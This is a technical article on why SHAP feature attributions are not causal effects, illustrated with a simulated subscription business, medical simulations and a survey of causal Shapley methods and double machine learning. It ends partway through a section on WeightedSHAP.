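Discount, ad spend and bugs reported were also the three most important features in the SHAP ranking. A manager who used the ranking to decide what to change would raise the advertising budget, cut discounts and perhaps allow more bugs. More advertising and more bugs would achieve nothing or do slight harm, and cutting discounts would lose a few customers.

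The model correctly learned that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and a finance team forecasting next year's revenue should want it to use that pattern. Using another value function would not have helped. The library used path-dependent TreeSHAP because the code supplies no background data, but marginal SHAP would have shown the same pattern, since the model's predictions rise with the number of reported bugs.

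### An unmeasured common cause

The patterns for bug reports and discounts both come from product need, a confounder that the company does not measure. A confounder is a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome.

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more willing to report them. In the simulation, a customer with a product need of 1 reports about 73 percent of the bugs they encounter, compared with about 27 percent for a customer with a need of −1. The same difference in need adds about 2.5 to the log-odds of renewal, while each bug subtracts 0.0175. A bug report is therefore mainly a sign that the customer needs the product. Filing the report has no effect on renewal, and the bug itself makes renewal slightly less likely.

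Discounts show the opposite pattern, because the sales staff offer larger ones to customers they expect to lose. Under the simulation's formulas, a discount 10 percentage points larger goes with a product need about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on average. The lower need reduces the log-odds of renewal by about 0.8, while the larger discount itself raises them by 0.035. The model's estimate reflects only the sum of these two effects, which is strongly negative.

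In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained an XGBoost model to diagnose kidney disease. In the simulation, diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but the dataset has no column for diabetes. Insulin has no effect on the kidneys in the simulation, yet it was the most important feature, with positive SHAP values for patients who took it. Doctors who concluded from this that insulin causes kidney disease would take it away from people with diabetes.

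That model would have passed the usual checks. It was well calibrated on 100,000 new patients: its predicted risks matched the observed frequencies. When one patient with kidney disease and one without were chosen at random, it gave the patient with the disease a higher risk 80 percent of the time. Predictive accuracy is not evidence that a feature is a cause, because a proxy for diabetes predicts well as long as doctors keep prescribing insulin to the same kinds of patients.

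### One proxy for several causes

Ad spend has no hidden confounder in the subscription example. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product often and to those whose product was recently upgraded, and it records both monthly usage and the date of the last upgrade. Ad spend has no effect on renewal, yet its SHAP values rose with spending and it ranked among the top three features.

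This happens because ad spend duplicates information in other columns. It roughly equals monthly usage plus a bonus for a recent upgrade, so one column summarises two real causes. XGBoost limits the complexity of its trees to avoid fitting noise (regularisation). In a tree with at most two levels of splits, one split on ad spend captures some information about both causes, whereas splitting on usage and upgrade date separately uses both levels. The model therefore tends to rely on ad spend instead of the causes.

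Once a customer's usage and upgrade date are known, ad spend adds nothing to the prediction. A second model that ignored ad spend could therefore be just as accurate, and marginal SHAP would give advertising a value of zero. When similarly accurate models rank features differently, as in Salih and colleagues' heart attack data, at most one of them can rank the causes correctly.

In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) describes such cases as good explanations of potentially bad models. If a model uses the "wrong" one of two highly correlated features, a good explanation should reveal that. This helps an auditor only if they already know which feature is the wrong one.

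Dillon and colleagues consider the advertising result more dangerous than the one about bugs because it is plausible. Nobody would believe that bugs keep customers, so that result prompts an investigation. With advertising, the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

An implausible explanation is also a poor reason to reject a model. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, some patients were in hospital because of their age and others because of kidney disease. Selecting patients this way made older ones appear to be at lower risk, which is an example of collider bias. The pattern contradicts medical knowledge, but it is true of hospital patients and improves predictions for them.

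### An effect that passes through another feature

SHAP can also understate the effect of a real cause. In the subscription example, a sales call makes renewal more likely, partly because it adds to the customer's interactions with the company. Interactions are a mediator, a variable on the causal path from the feature to the outcome. The model includes both features, and the number of calls adds less to its prediction when the number of interactions is already included. SHAP therefore assigns part of the calls' effect to interactions, and the SHAP values for calls rise less steeply than the true effect.

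In the code, one more call adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through the extra interaction and about 0.126 by raising product need. Dillon and colleagues attribute the understatement mainly to interactions, but usage, discounts and bug reports also carry some information about product need, so SHAP can attribute part of the 0.126 to them instead.

When Dillon and colleagues removed the mediator and trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came much closer to the true effect. This works because the number of calls is random in the simulation. If the company had called its most loyal customers more often, the SHAP values for calls would also have reflected the effect of loyalty.

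In a simulation by Carriero and colleagues, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease, and smoking has no other effect on the kidneys. Because the model already included blood pressure, smoking added almost nothing to its predictions and came last in the SHAP ranking. A reader could conclude that smoking does not matter for the kidneys, although quitting would lower the risk of kidney disease.

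To measure a feature's full effect, a model has to include confounders and leave out mediators. Sales calls influence both interactions and renewal, so a model has to include them to measure the effect of interactions on renewal. To measure the full effect of sales calls, it has to leave interactions out. No single model can do both, so no single SHAP plot can show the full effect of every feature. Carriero and colleagues note that the same holds for ordinary regression, where epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for interpreting every coefficient in a published table as an effect. The assumptions needed for this interpretation typically hold for one variable at most.

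### When a SHAP pattern matches a causal effect

The SHAP values for the economy did follow its true effect. In the simulation, the state of a customer's regional economy is random and unrelated to any other feature or to product need. The model therefore can't use another feature as a proxy for the economy, and the economy's association with renewal reflects only its own effect.

Dillon and colleagues give two conditions for SHAP values to match a feature's real-world effect. The feature must be independent of both the other features in the model and any unmeasured variables that influence the outcome. The model must also have learned the relationship well. Features rarely meet the two independence conditions naturally, but randomly assigned features do. If the company had assigned its discounts at random, the SHAP values for discount would have risen slightly, as they should.

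Analysts can use data to check only one of these conditions. The SHAP library can group features by how much of their information about the outcome overlaps. In its plot, ad spend joins monthly usage and last upgrade early, while the economy joins last. But discount and bugs reported also look fairly independent of the other recorded features, and they gave the most misleading results. The recorded data don't show that product need is missing, so someone who knows the business has to point it out.

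*Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* relies on independence to give SHAP values a causal meaning. The method converts patients' records into statistically independent "sources" and trains models to predict from them whether a nodule is malignant. It then treats the average positive SHAP value of a source as its causal effect. Independence prevents the models from using one source as a proxy for another, which was the problem in the advertising example, but it does not account for unmeasured causes. The researchers also compared the 20 highest-ranked sources with a reference list of causes, and this outside check supports a causal reading more strongly than independence does.

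### Double machine learning

When all the confounders are in the data, a different calculation can recover a causal effect from it. Double machine learning, also called debiased machine learning, estimates the effect of one chosen feature at a time. For advertising, it works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict a customer's ad spend $D$ from the possible confounders, which may include any feature that advertising does not influence.
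2. Train a second model to predict renewal $Y$ from the same confounders.
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual values, and measure how the remainder of $Y$ changes with the remainder of $D$.

With a straight line in the last step, the estimated effect per unit of ad spend is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (Y_i - \hat Y_i)(D_i - \hat D_i)}{\sum_i (D_i - \hat D_i)^2},$$

where $\hat Y_i$ and $\hat D_i$ are the predictions for customer $i$.

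The subtraction removes the part of ad spend that usage and upgrades explain. The remaining variation is effectively random, because some customers received slightly more advertising than similar customers for reasons unrelated to renewal. If advertising worked, those customers would renew slightly more often than predicted.

The misleading SHAP plot came from a single model trained on all the features. Regularisation can shift the influence of usage onto ad spend in such a model. Double machine learning avoids this by using the confounders to predict the feature of interest and the outcome in separate models, and small errors in the two predictions largely cancel out of the estimate. Researchers usually add cross-fitting, in which the predictions for each case come from models trained on other cases. Otherwise a flexible model could memorise some of the random variation that the last step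 needs.

Dillon and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.85 for ad spend, so they found no evidence of an effect. A high p-value cannot prove that an effect is zero, particularly when little independent variation remains. In this case, usage and upgrades determine all of ad spend except for a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. But the data was simulated with a true effect of zero, and the SHAP plot of the same data had shown a clear positive pattern.

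The analyst still has to decide which features are confounders. If the analyst controls for interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls, double machine learning measures only the part of the effect that does not pass through interactions. Dillon and colleagues advise controlling for a feature when in doubt, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split real effects, while a missing one tends to produce effects that do not exist. This rule of thumb is reasonable, but it fails for colliders, where the control itself creates a false association.

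The method failed for discounts. Dillon and colleagues controlled for all seven other recorded features and still estimated a large negative effect, when the true effect is slightly positive. This happened because subtracting the predictions removes only what the recorded features can explain. The remainder of the discount still depends on the sales staff's judgement of how much the customer needs the product, and the remainder of renewal still depends on that need.

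If product need $U$ influences the outcome in a straight line with coefficient $\gamma$, the estimate approaches

$$\theta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde U, \tilde D)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde D)}$$

instead of the true effect $\theta$. The tildes mark the parts of product need and discount that the recorded features cannot predict. The second term is negative because customers with greater need get smaller discounts. It does not shrink as the dataset grows, so with more data the analyst only becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

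The remedy is to measure product need or a close proxy for it, or to find variation in discounts that is unrelated to product need. A randomised experiment provides such variation directly. Dillon and colleagues also list methods for cases where only part of the variation is random. For instance, a company that cannot force customers to try a new feature can email a random selection of them to suggest it. If customers qualify for an offer once their revenue exceeds $5,000 a month, the company can compare customers just above and just below that threshold.

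### Keeping the two analyses apart

*Modeling Drug Overdose Mortality Levels Using Social Vulnerability Indicators in U.S. Counties* (Guo, Liu and Noor-E-Alam, November 2026) applies both tools to real data, each for a different task. The study covers about 3,130 counties in three two-year periods from 2016 to 2021. It measures vulnerability with an official index that ranks counties from 0 to 1 by poverty, disability, housing, minority population and similar indicators.

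They first trained XGBoost models on the separate indicators and used SHAP to describe the models. Disability and unemployment were among the indicators that raised predicted mortality most, while a larger minority population lowered it in all three periods. When they added up the contributions within each county, opposing ones cancelled out, reducing the overall index's apparent importance by about 35 percent. They state that the SHAP values describe the fitted model and are not causal effects.

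They used double machine learning with five-fold cross-fitting to estimate the index's causal effect, controlling for population, density, sex ratio, type of local economy, region and several other characteristics. They did not control for the index's own components, because adjusting for poverty while estimating the effect of an index that contains poverty would remove part of the effect. Mortality rose with vulnerability through the middle of the county ranking and then declined among the most vulnerable counties, a pattern that a single SHAP ranking of the indicators could not have shown.

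Guo and colleagues interpret their estimate as a difference between otherwise similar counties at different ranks, because a county's rank depends on all other counties and no policy sets it. Even that interpretation requires the controls to cover every important confounder. None of them measures the local supply of drugs such as fentanyl, which could explain part of the pattern if it differs between more and less vulnerable counties for reasons unrelated to vulnerability. The study cannot rule this out, but it lists its controls, so readers can check which confounders are missing.

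### How often researchers read SHAP values as causes

Of 150 business research papers from 2018 to 2024 that used SHAP or LIME, a similar explanation method, 42 percent used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model. The most common claim was that a feature has a positive or negative relationship with the outcome, often in wording such as "has a positive impact on". Some of these conclusions may concern only correlations, so the share of papers that made causal claims could be lower.

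The habit of describing associations as causes is older than SHAP and extends beyond it. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 194,631 articles that used data from a single point in time. Such data can rarely establish causes, but on average 46 percent of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual share rose from 20 percent in 2000 to 60 percent. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took such abstracts as causal evidence. Researchers who describe SHAP values as causal effects may therefore be following the conventions of their fields as much as misunderstanding the method.

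These studies include no comparable count for medicine, but epidemiologists have noticed the same practice there. Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, report a surge of health studies that use SHAP to identify risk factors and disease mechanisms. They write that many researchers use it to look for causes because deep learning has no established causal methods. They tested this use on 100,000 simulated children followed from birth to age 16. The children became ill according to fixed rules, such as having at least one loss in the family during the first two years of life, so the researchers knew the exact causes. The SHAP values often did not match these causes, even when the models' predictions were excellent.

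*Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* says that another team's SHAP analysis revealed a "non-linear dose-effect relationship" between heavy metal exposure and the risk of coronary heart disease. A dose-effect relationship means that more exposure causes more disease. Heavy metals may well harm the heart, but the SHAP values would look much the same if high exposure were only a sign of smoking or living in a polluted city.

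Many recent papers warn against reading SHAP values as real-world effects. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP value for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* notes that the top predictors of how patients respond to GLP-1 drugs may only be markers of how ill the patients are.

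A study can warn against reading SHAP rankings causally and still use them to guide action. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a study of cognitive decline, states that the importance of gait speed does not imply that walking faster would help. It then feeds the ranking into a module that matches modifiable features, including gait speed, with interventions. The study cites existing guidelines for the interventions, and those may be well founded. But the ranking still influences which interventions a patient is offered, and a feature can rank high because it is an early symptom of decline rather than a cause.

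A similar problem arises in public policy. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026), which predicts where few US households have broadband, says it treats feature importance as predictive, not causal, throughout. Yet it adapts a method from surgery that uses SHAP to find "modifiable risk factors", and the study it says it follows most closely turned SHAP values for 3.5 million commutes into policy recommendations. Calling a factor modifiable encourages readers to try to change it. For example, if households with low incomes also tend to lack computers, a model might rely mainly on computer ownership. A programme that gave out computers could then fail because the households still could not afford a connection.

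## Shapley methods that use a causal graph

Ordinary SHAP cannot use the knowledge that income influences whether a household owns a computer, and not the reverse. Several variants let users supply this knowledge as a causal graph or a partial order of causes. Most of them still explain the model, by measuring how its output would respond if someone changed features in the world and the changes affected other features. Two others, do-Shapley and cc-Shapley, attribute the outcome itself to the features, instead of the model's output.

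Suppose a model returns $f(x) = x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. Both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, and the instance is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. *Causal Shapley Values* uses a model of this form to compare four possible sources of the correlation:

| Source of the correlation | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
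| $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| $x_2$ influences $x_1$ | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A hidden cause influences both | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
| Each influences the other | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) |

The data are the same in all four rows, so marginal and conditional SHAP cannot tell them apart.

### Restricting the order of the features

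Ordinary Shapley values give every order of the features the same weight. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow any weights $w(\pi)$ on the orders $\pi$, provided that the weights are not negative and sum to 1:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

To explain a prediction by its root causes, asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, and weight those orders equally. They use the conditional value function. If $x_1$ influences $x_2$ in the example, the only remaining order adds $x_1$ first, which raises the value from 0 to 0.6, and then $x_2$, which raises it to 1.

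Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy every Shapley axiom except symmetry, which Frye and colleagues drop deliberately. If one feature fully determines another and the two are equally informative, symmetry forces them to share the credit equally, but an analyst may want to give all of it to the cause. Knowing that one feature precedes the others is enough to use the method, so it doesn't require a complete causal graph.

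Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric Shapley values to a neural network that predicts income from census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features in the ordering. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. It gained credit because it predicts features later in the ordering, such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

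However, an earlier feature does not necessarily cause everything it is correlated with. Asymmetric values give it credit for the whole correlation, including any part that comes from a common cause or from how the survey selected people.

Features can also be ordered from effects to causes. In a simulation of college admissions, 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women were admitted, but only because women more often applied to the more competitive department. In a second, unfair version, men were also more likely to have an unrecorded referral, and the rates were 64 and 36 percent. Frye and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and placed department before gender, so that gender's value measured only what it added once the department was known. The value was close to zero in the fair version and clearly positive in the unfair one, while ordinary Shapley values are generally nonzero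 in both. The test relies on correctly judging that department choice is a legitimate route for gender to affect admission. It can also fail if something unrecorded, such as ability, affects both department choice and admission.

Asymmetric Shapley values require no causal knowledge when the features are successive moments in time. For a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 of 178 time steps. Their running total closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the first part of each recording.

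### Changing features in the world

Causal Shapley values keep the equal weights and change the value function to

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues use the same notation to justify marginal SHAP, but they intervene on the model's inputs. Here the intervention changes the real features, so it can affect other features before their values enter the model.

If $x_1$ influences $x_2$, setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the expected $x_2$ to 0.6. Setting $x_2$ to 1 fixes the output at 1. The four coalitions then have the same values as under conditional SHAP, so the attributions are (0.3, 0.7). If $x_2$ influences $x_1$, or a hidden cause influences both, setting $x_1$ does not change $x_2$, so $x_1$ adds nothing to any coalition and gets zero. With a hidden cause, asymmetric values would still give $x_1$ 0.3, because they use conditional expectations, which are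 the same whether or not the correlation is causal.

With a complete graph and no hidden common causes, one can calculate the distribution of the unknown features after an intervention from

$$P\bigl(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr) = \prod_{j \notin S} P(X_j \mid \text{parents of } X_j),$$

where the parents of a feature are its direct causes, and any parent in $S$ takes its set value. Because analysts rarely have such a graph, *Causal Shapley Values* also offers a version that needs less. The analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group, the analyst then states whether the remaining correlation within it comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. Under a hidden cause, setting one feature leaves the rest of the group alone. Under mutual influence, it changes them. The *shapr* package implements both asymmetric and causal Shapley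 values with this kind of input.

The paper's main example is a boosted-tree model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted roughly 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal SHAP explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values heavily emphasised the season, while causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature. The paper supports this balance by citing psychological theories of how people assign causes, but it did not test the explanations on users.

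A causal graph does not prevent unrealistic inputs. Suppose one temperature sensor repeats another's reading, so that $x_1$ determines $x_2$, and the model is $10x_1 - 9x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ free to vary, so the model receives readings that disagree. At (1, 1), the causal Shapley values are (5.5, −4.5), while asymmetric Shapley values, which use conditional expectations, are (1, 0). Tampering with the second sensor really would make the readings disagree, but the training data contained no such readings, so the model may respond to them arbitrarily.

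### Credit for edges instead of features

When $x_1$ acts only through $x_2$, any method that divides a total credit of 1 between the two features can credit $x_1$ only by taking credit away from $x_2$. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by assigning credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features.

One example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, which both make the pavement wet. The model directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit, and causal Shapley values divide the credit among the features. Under causal Shapley values, a feature can therefore lose importance merely because the graph includes more of its effects.

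Shapley Flow starts with all features at background values and lets the new values travel along one path at a time from the sources of the graph to the model's output. Each path receives the change in output that it causes, averaged over the possible orders. The credit of an edge is the sum over all paths that use it:

$$\phi(e) = \sum_{p \text{ containing } e} \tilde\phi(p).$$

In the shared example with $x_1$ influencing $x_2$, we can write $x_2 = 0.6x_1 + u$, where $u$ is everything else that determines $x_2$. At (1, 1), $u$ is 0.4. With average background values, the credit is:

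| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $x_2$ | 0.6 |
| $u$ to $x_2$ | 0.4 |
| $x_2$ to the model | 1 |
| $x_1$ to the model | 0 |

The edges that enter the model carry the marginal SHAP values, (0, 1). The edges that leave the sources carry the asymmetric values, 0.6 and 0.4. Any line drawn across the graph between the sources and the output cuts edges whose credit adds up to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies versions of efficiency, additivity and the dummy axiom on every such line and gives an edge the same credit on every line that cuts it. But if a feature's value is the sum of the credit on its outgoing edges, the values do not satisfy efficiency in the usual sense. $x_1$ has 0.6 and $x_2$ has 1, which add up to 1.6 because the same 0.6 passes through both.

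Wang and colleagues tested linear models on simulated data and on health data from 9,932 people. Shapley Flow recovered the direct and indirect effects without error, while every other method got at least one of the two wrong. These tests checked the method's arithmetic, since it was given the same graph that defined the correct effects.

Their more informative comparison is for one 40-year-old in a boosted-tree model of mortality. Age had a marginal value of 0.10 and an asymmetric value of 0.16, but a conditional value of −0.26, as if being older protected this person. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older. When magnesium was added before age, the expected age rose above 40, and adding the true age then lowered the predicted risk. The conditional value correctly describes how knowing the person's age changes the prediction, but it is misleading about the effect of ageing.

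*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also works with edges but restores ordinary efficiency. Its method, DAG-SHAP, treats each edge as a player. An edge can join the coalition only after the edges that lead into its starting node. When an edge joins, DAG-SHAP fixes the value sent along it and leaves all other edges unchanged. A feature's attribution is the sum of its outgoing edges' attributions.

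In the shared example, this gives (0.6, 0.4), the same as asymmetric values. The methods differ when features interact. For the model $x_1x_2$ with the same data, the average prediction is 0.6 and the prediction at (1, 1) is 1. Asymmetric values give $x_1$ no credit because the expected output is still 0.6 once $x_1 = 1$ is known, so the whole gap of 0.4 goes to $x_2$. DAG-SHAP also counts the order in which $x_1$'s direct edge to the model joins after $x_2$'s, so $x_1$ gets some credit for the interaction and the values are about (0.13, 0.27). However, DAG-SHAP also creates another kind of unrealistic input. In some steps, it generates $x_2$ from $x_1 = 1$ but passes a random $x_1$ to the model.

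Sun and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated outcome, $X_1X_3 + X_2X_4$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ also influence $X_3$ and $X_4$. With a neural network, the mean error was 6.8 for DAG-SHAP, 19.8 for marginal SHAP, 31.0 for conditional SHAP, 58.8 for causal Shapley values and 78.9 for asymmetric values. DAG-SHAP also had the smallest error on census and wage data. But these errors measure agreement with one view of how to divide credit, because they built the reference values by splitting each cause into one copy per outgoing edge and applying asymmetric causal values to the copies, which is close to the definition of DAG-SHAP.

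They left Shapley Flow out of the comparison on the grounds that it gives only the graph's sources their own contributions. Wang and colleagues handle this by adding a source like $u$ for every feature.

### Attributing the outcome itself

All of these methods describe a model. If a model predicts kidney disease from insulin prescriptions, causal Shapley values credit insulin, because changing a patient's prescription would change the prediction. Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022 to attribute the outcome $Y$ instead:

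$$v(S) = E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

Suppose $f(x) = x_2$ correctly predicts an outcome $Y$ whose average is 0. If $x_2$ influences $Y$ and there is no confounding, do-Shapley gives the same values as causal Shapley. But if $x_2$ is only a symptom of $Y$, changing the features does not affect $Y$, so do-Shapley gives (0, 0). The do-Shapley values add up to the effect on $Y$ of setting all the features, which may differ from the prediction minus the average prediction.

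This requires more knowledge than explaining a model. According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, the analyst must know the graph, including how the features relate to the outcome, and every coalition's effect must be identifiable, meaning that it can be computed from the graph and the observed data. The graph may contain hidden confounders as long as these effects remain identifiable.

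A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable to the graph, which makes it possible to simulate any intervention. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that calculating the values exactly still takes exponential time in general, because each coalition is a separate intervention.

do-Shapley ignores symptoms even when they are what a doctor needs for a diagnosis. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, wanted to keep credit for informative symptoms but remove associations that arise only from looking at features together. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$:

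$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}.$$

In this simulation, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they eat for breakfast. But glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, here diabetes and breakfast. Once we know its value, each cause becomes informative about the other. For a patient with a glucose of 130, the probability of diabetes is 18 percent if we don't know what they ate. It falls to 0.5 percent if they ate 85 grams of carbohydrates, because breakfast explains the reading, and rises to 94 percent if they ate only 35 grams. Breakfast acts as a suppressor, a feature that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. A SHAP plot shows large breakfasts with negative values, as if they protected against diabetes.

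Martin and Haufe observe the feature of interest but intervene on the others. They replace the usual marginal contribution with

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

and keep the Shapley weights. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 130, the reading no longer carries information about either of its causes, so breakfast contributes nothing. For the patient who ate 85 grams, and a model that returns the true probability, the methods give:

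| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Causal Shapley | −0.19 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| Asymmetric, breakfast first | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Causal Shapley values give breakfast an even larger negative share, because the model lowers its prediction for large breakfasts. With cc-Shapley, breakfast gets no share, and the shares no longer add up to the prediction. Martin and Haufe write that cc-Shapley credits a suppressor's information to the feature it helps. But in this example glucose gets the same value as under conditional SHAP, which already credited it with that information.

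cc-Shapley provably assigns zero to any feature that the graph separates from the outcome. Asymmetric Shapley values also handle the breakfast example correctly, but they can assign zero to an informative symptom. For example, if diabetes affected one symptom only through another, the later symptom would always be added after the earlier one and would provide no new information. cc-Shapley avoids this problem because it always includes the term in which the feature is considered alone.

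A second simulation used body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar as features, with a high body mass index raising the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. When a second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it changed the first feature's regression coefficient considerably, but intervening on it did not change the coefficient. On real measurements of eight proteins with an accepted causal graph, cc-Shapley values were closer than ordinary Shapley values to each protein's individual association with the target. This is weaker evidence because the correct values are unknown.

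cc-Shapley values describe associations with the outcome, excluding those that colliders create. They are not causal effects. In the diabetes simulation, for example, glucose gets credit even though lowering it would not cure the disease.

### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to remove the need for an expert's graph. Their method has four steps:

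1. The PC algorithm learns a graph by testing which variables become independent once others are known.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each edge by regression. Multiplying strengths along each path to the outcome and adding up the paths gives a feature's total effect $W_i$.
3. The method calculates causal Shapley values on this graph and multiplies each by $|W_i| / \sum_j |W_j|$.
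4. It rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Ng and colleagues state that the resulting values keep SHAP's main properties. Efficiency holds unless the weighted values sum to zero, because the final rescaling enforces it. Symmetry fails whenever two features contribute equally to the model but have different estimated effects. The proof of consistency covers only the values before rescaling, and the claim that consistency also holds after rescaling is false.

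For two independent standard normal features and an outcome equal to $2x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, the causal weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For an accurate model at (0.5, −1.5), the ordinary SHAP values are (1, −1.5). Multiplying them by the weights gives (0.67, −0.5), which add up to 0.17 instead of −0.5. Rescaling to correct the sum multiplies both by −3 and gives (−2, 1.5), so both signs are wrong. If the model's coefficient for $x_1$ were 1 and the weights stayed the same, $x_1$ would receive 2. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the feature's value from 2 to −2, which violates consistency.

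The weighting also hides what the model does. In a simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of zero, and Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. Zero is correct for coffee's effect on cancer risk, but a nonzero marginal value means that the model used coffee.

Ng and colleagues report an error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP on these data, against 1.6 for the next best method. The error is the sum of squared differences from reference values for smoking and stress only, and those reference values come from ordinary SHAP on a model without coffee. On two medical datasets, they added features in order of importance and measured how well a random forest separated patients from others. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 and 0.627, against 0.859 and 0.626 for the best competitors. These differences are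 far smaller than the variation between runs, and rankings score well on this test if they put predictive features first, whether or not those features are causes.

In the shared example, PC would detect that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related but could not determine the direction of the arrow between them, because both directions fit normally distributed data equally well. PC also assumes that no hidden variable influences more than one recorded variable. Martin and Haufe could recover directions in their linear simulations with a different algorithm, but only because the noise was not normally distributed.

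### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

Rozenfeld argues, as do Wang and colleagues, that ordinary SHAP already makes implicit causal assumptions, so stating them is better. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit graph, but an explicit graph can still be wrong. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal relations would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to include only relations that an expert has verified.

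The effect of a wrong arrow depends on the method. If an analyst reverses the arrow between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the shared example, the causal Shapley value of $x_1$ changes by 0.3 and its asymmetric value by 0.6. Asymmetric values can change even when neither feature affects the other. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ comes first, the asymmetric values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ become 0 and 0.5, although the data and the model are the same. The causal Shapley values do not change.

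Partial confounding is harder to express. Suppose only 0.2 of the 0.6 correlation comes from $x_1$ influencing $x_2$, and the rest comes from a hidden cause. The correct causal Shapley values are then (0.1, 0.9). An analyst who supplies only an order of groups can get only (0.3, 0.7) or (0, 1), depending on the declared source of the correlation. All of these pairs add up to 1, so checking efficiency does not reveal the mistake. Calculating the values under each plausible graph at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of graph.

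Hidden causes shared by a feature and the outcome affect only the methods that attribute the outcome itself rather than the model's prediction. In the simulated subscription business, product need is such a cause. Causal Shapley values could still describe how the renewal model responds to discounts, because the model's formula is known, but they would reproduce its mistaken pattern that larger discounts make renewal less likely. do-Shapley addresses the company's question of how discounts affect actual renewals, but the recorded data do not identify that effect.

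## Why equal weights across coalition sizes can misrank features

Asymmetric Shapley values weight some feature orderings more than others, but another option is to treat all features alike and weight some coalition sizes more. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue that the Shapley formula's equal weights across coalition sizes can misrank features, and do so more often when features are strongly correlated. They use the conditional value function.

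### One average for each coalition size

A feature can join a coalition of any size from 0 to $d-1$. Its average marginal contribution to coalitions of size $j-1$ is

$$\Delta_j(x_i) = \frac{1}{\binom{d-1}{j-1}} \sum_{|S| = j-1} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where the sum covers the coalitions of that size without feature $i$. The Shapley value is the plain average of these $d$ numbers:

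$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \Delta_j(x_i).$$

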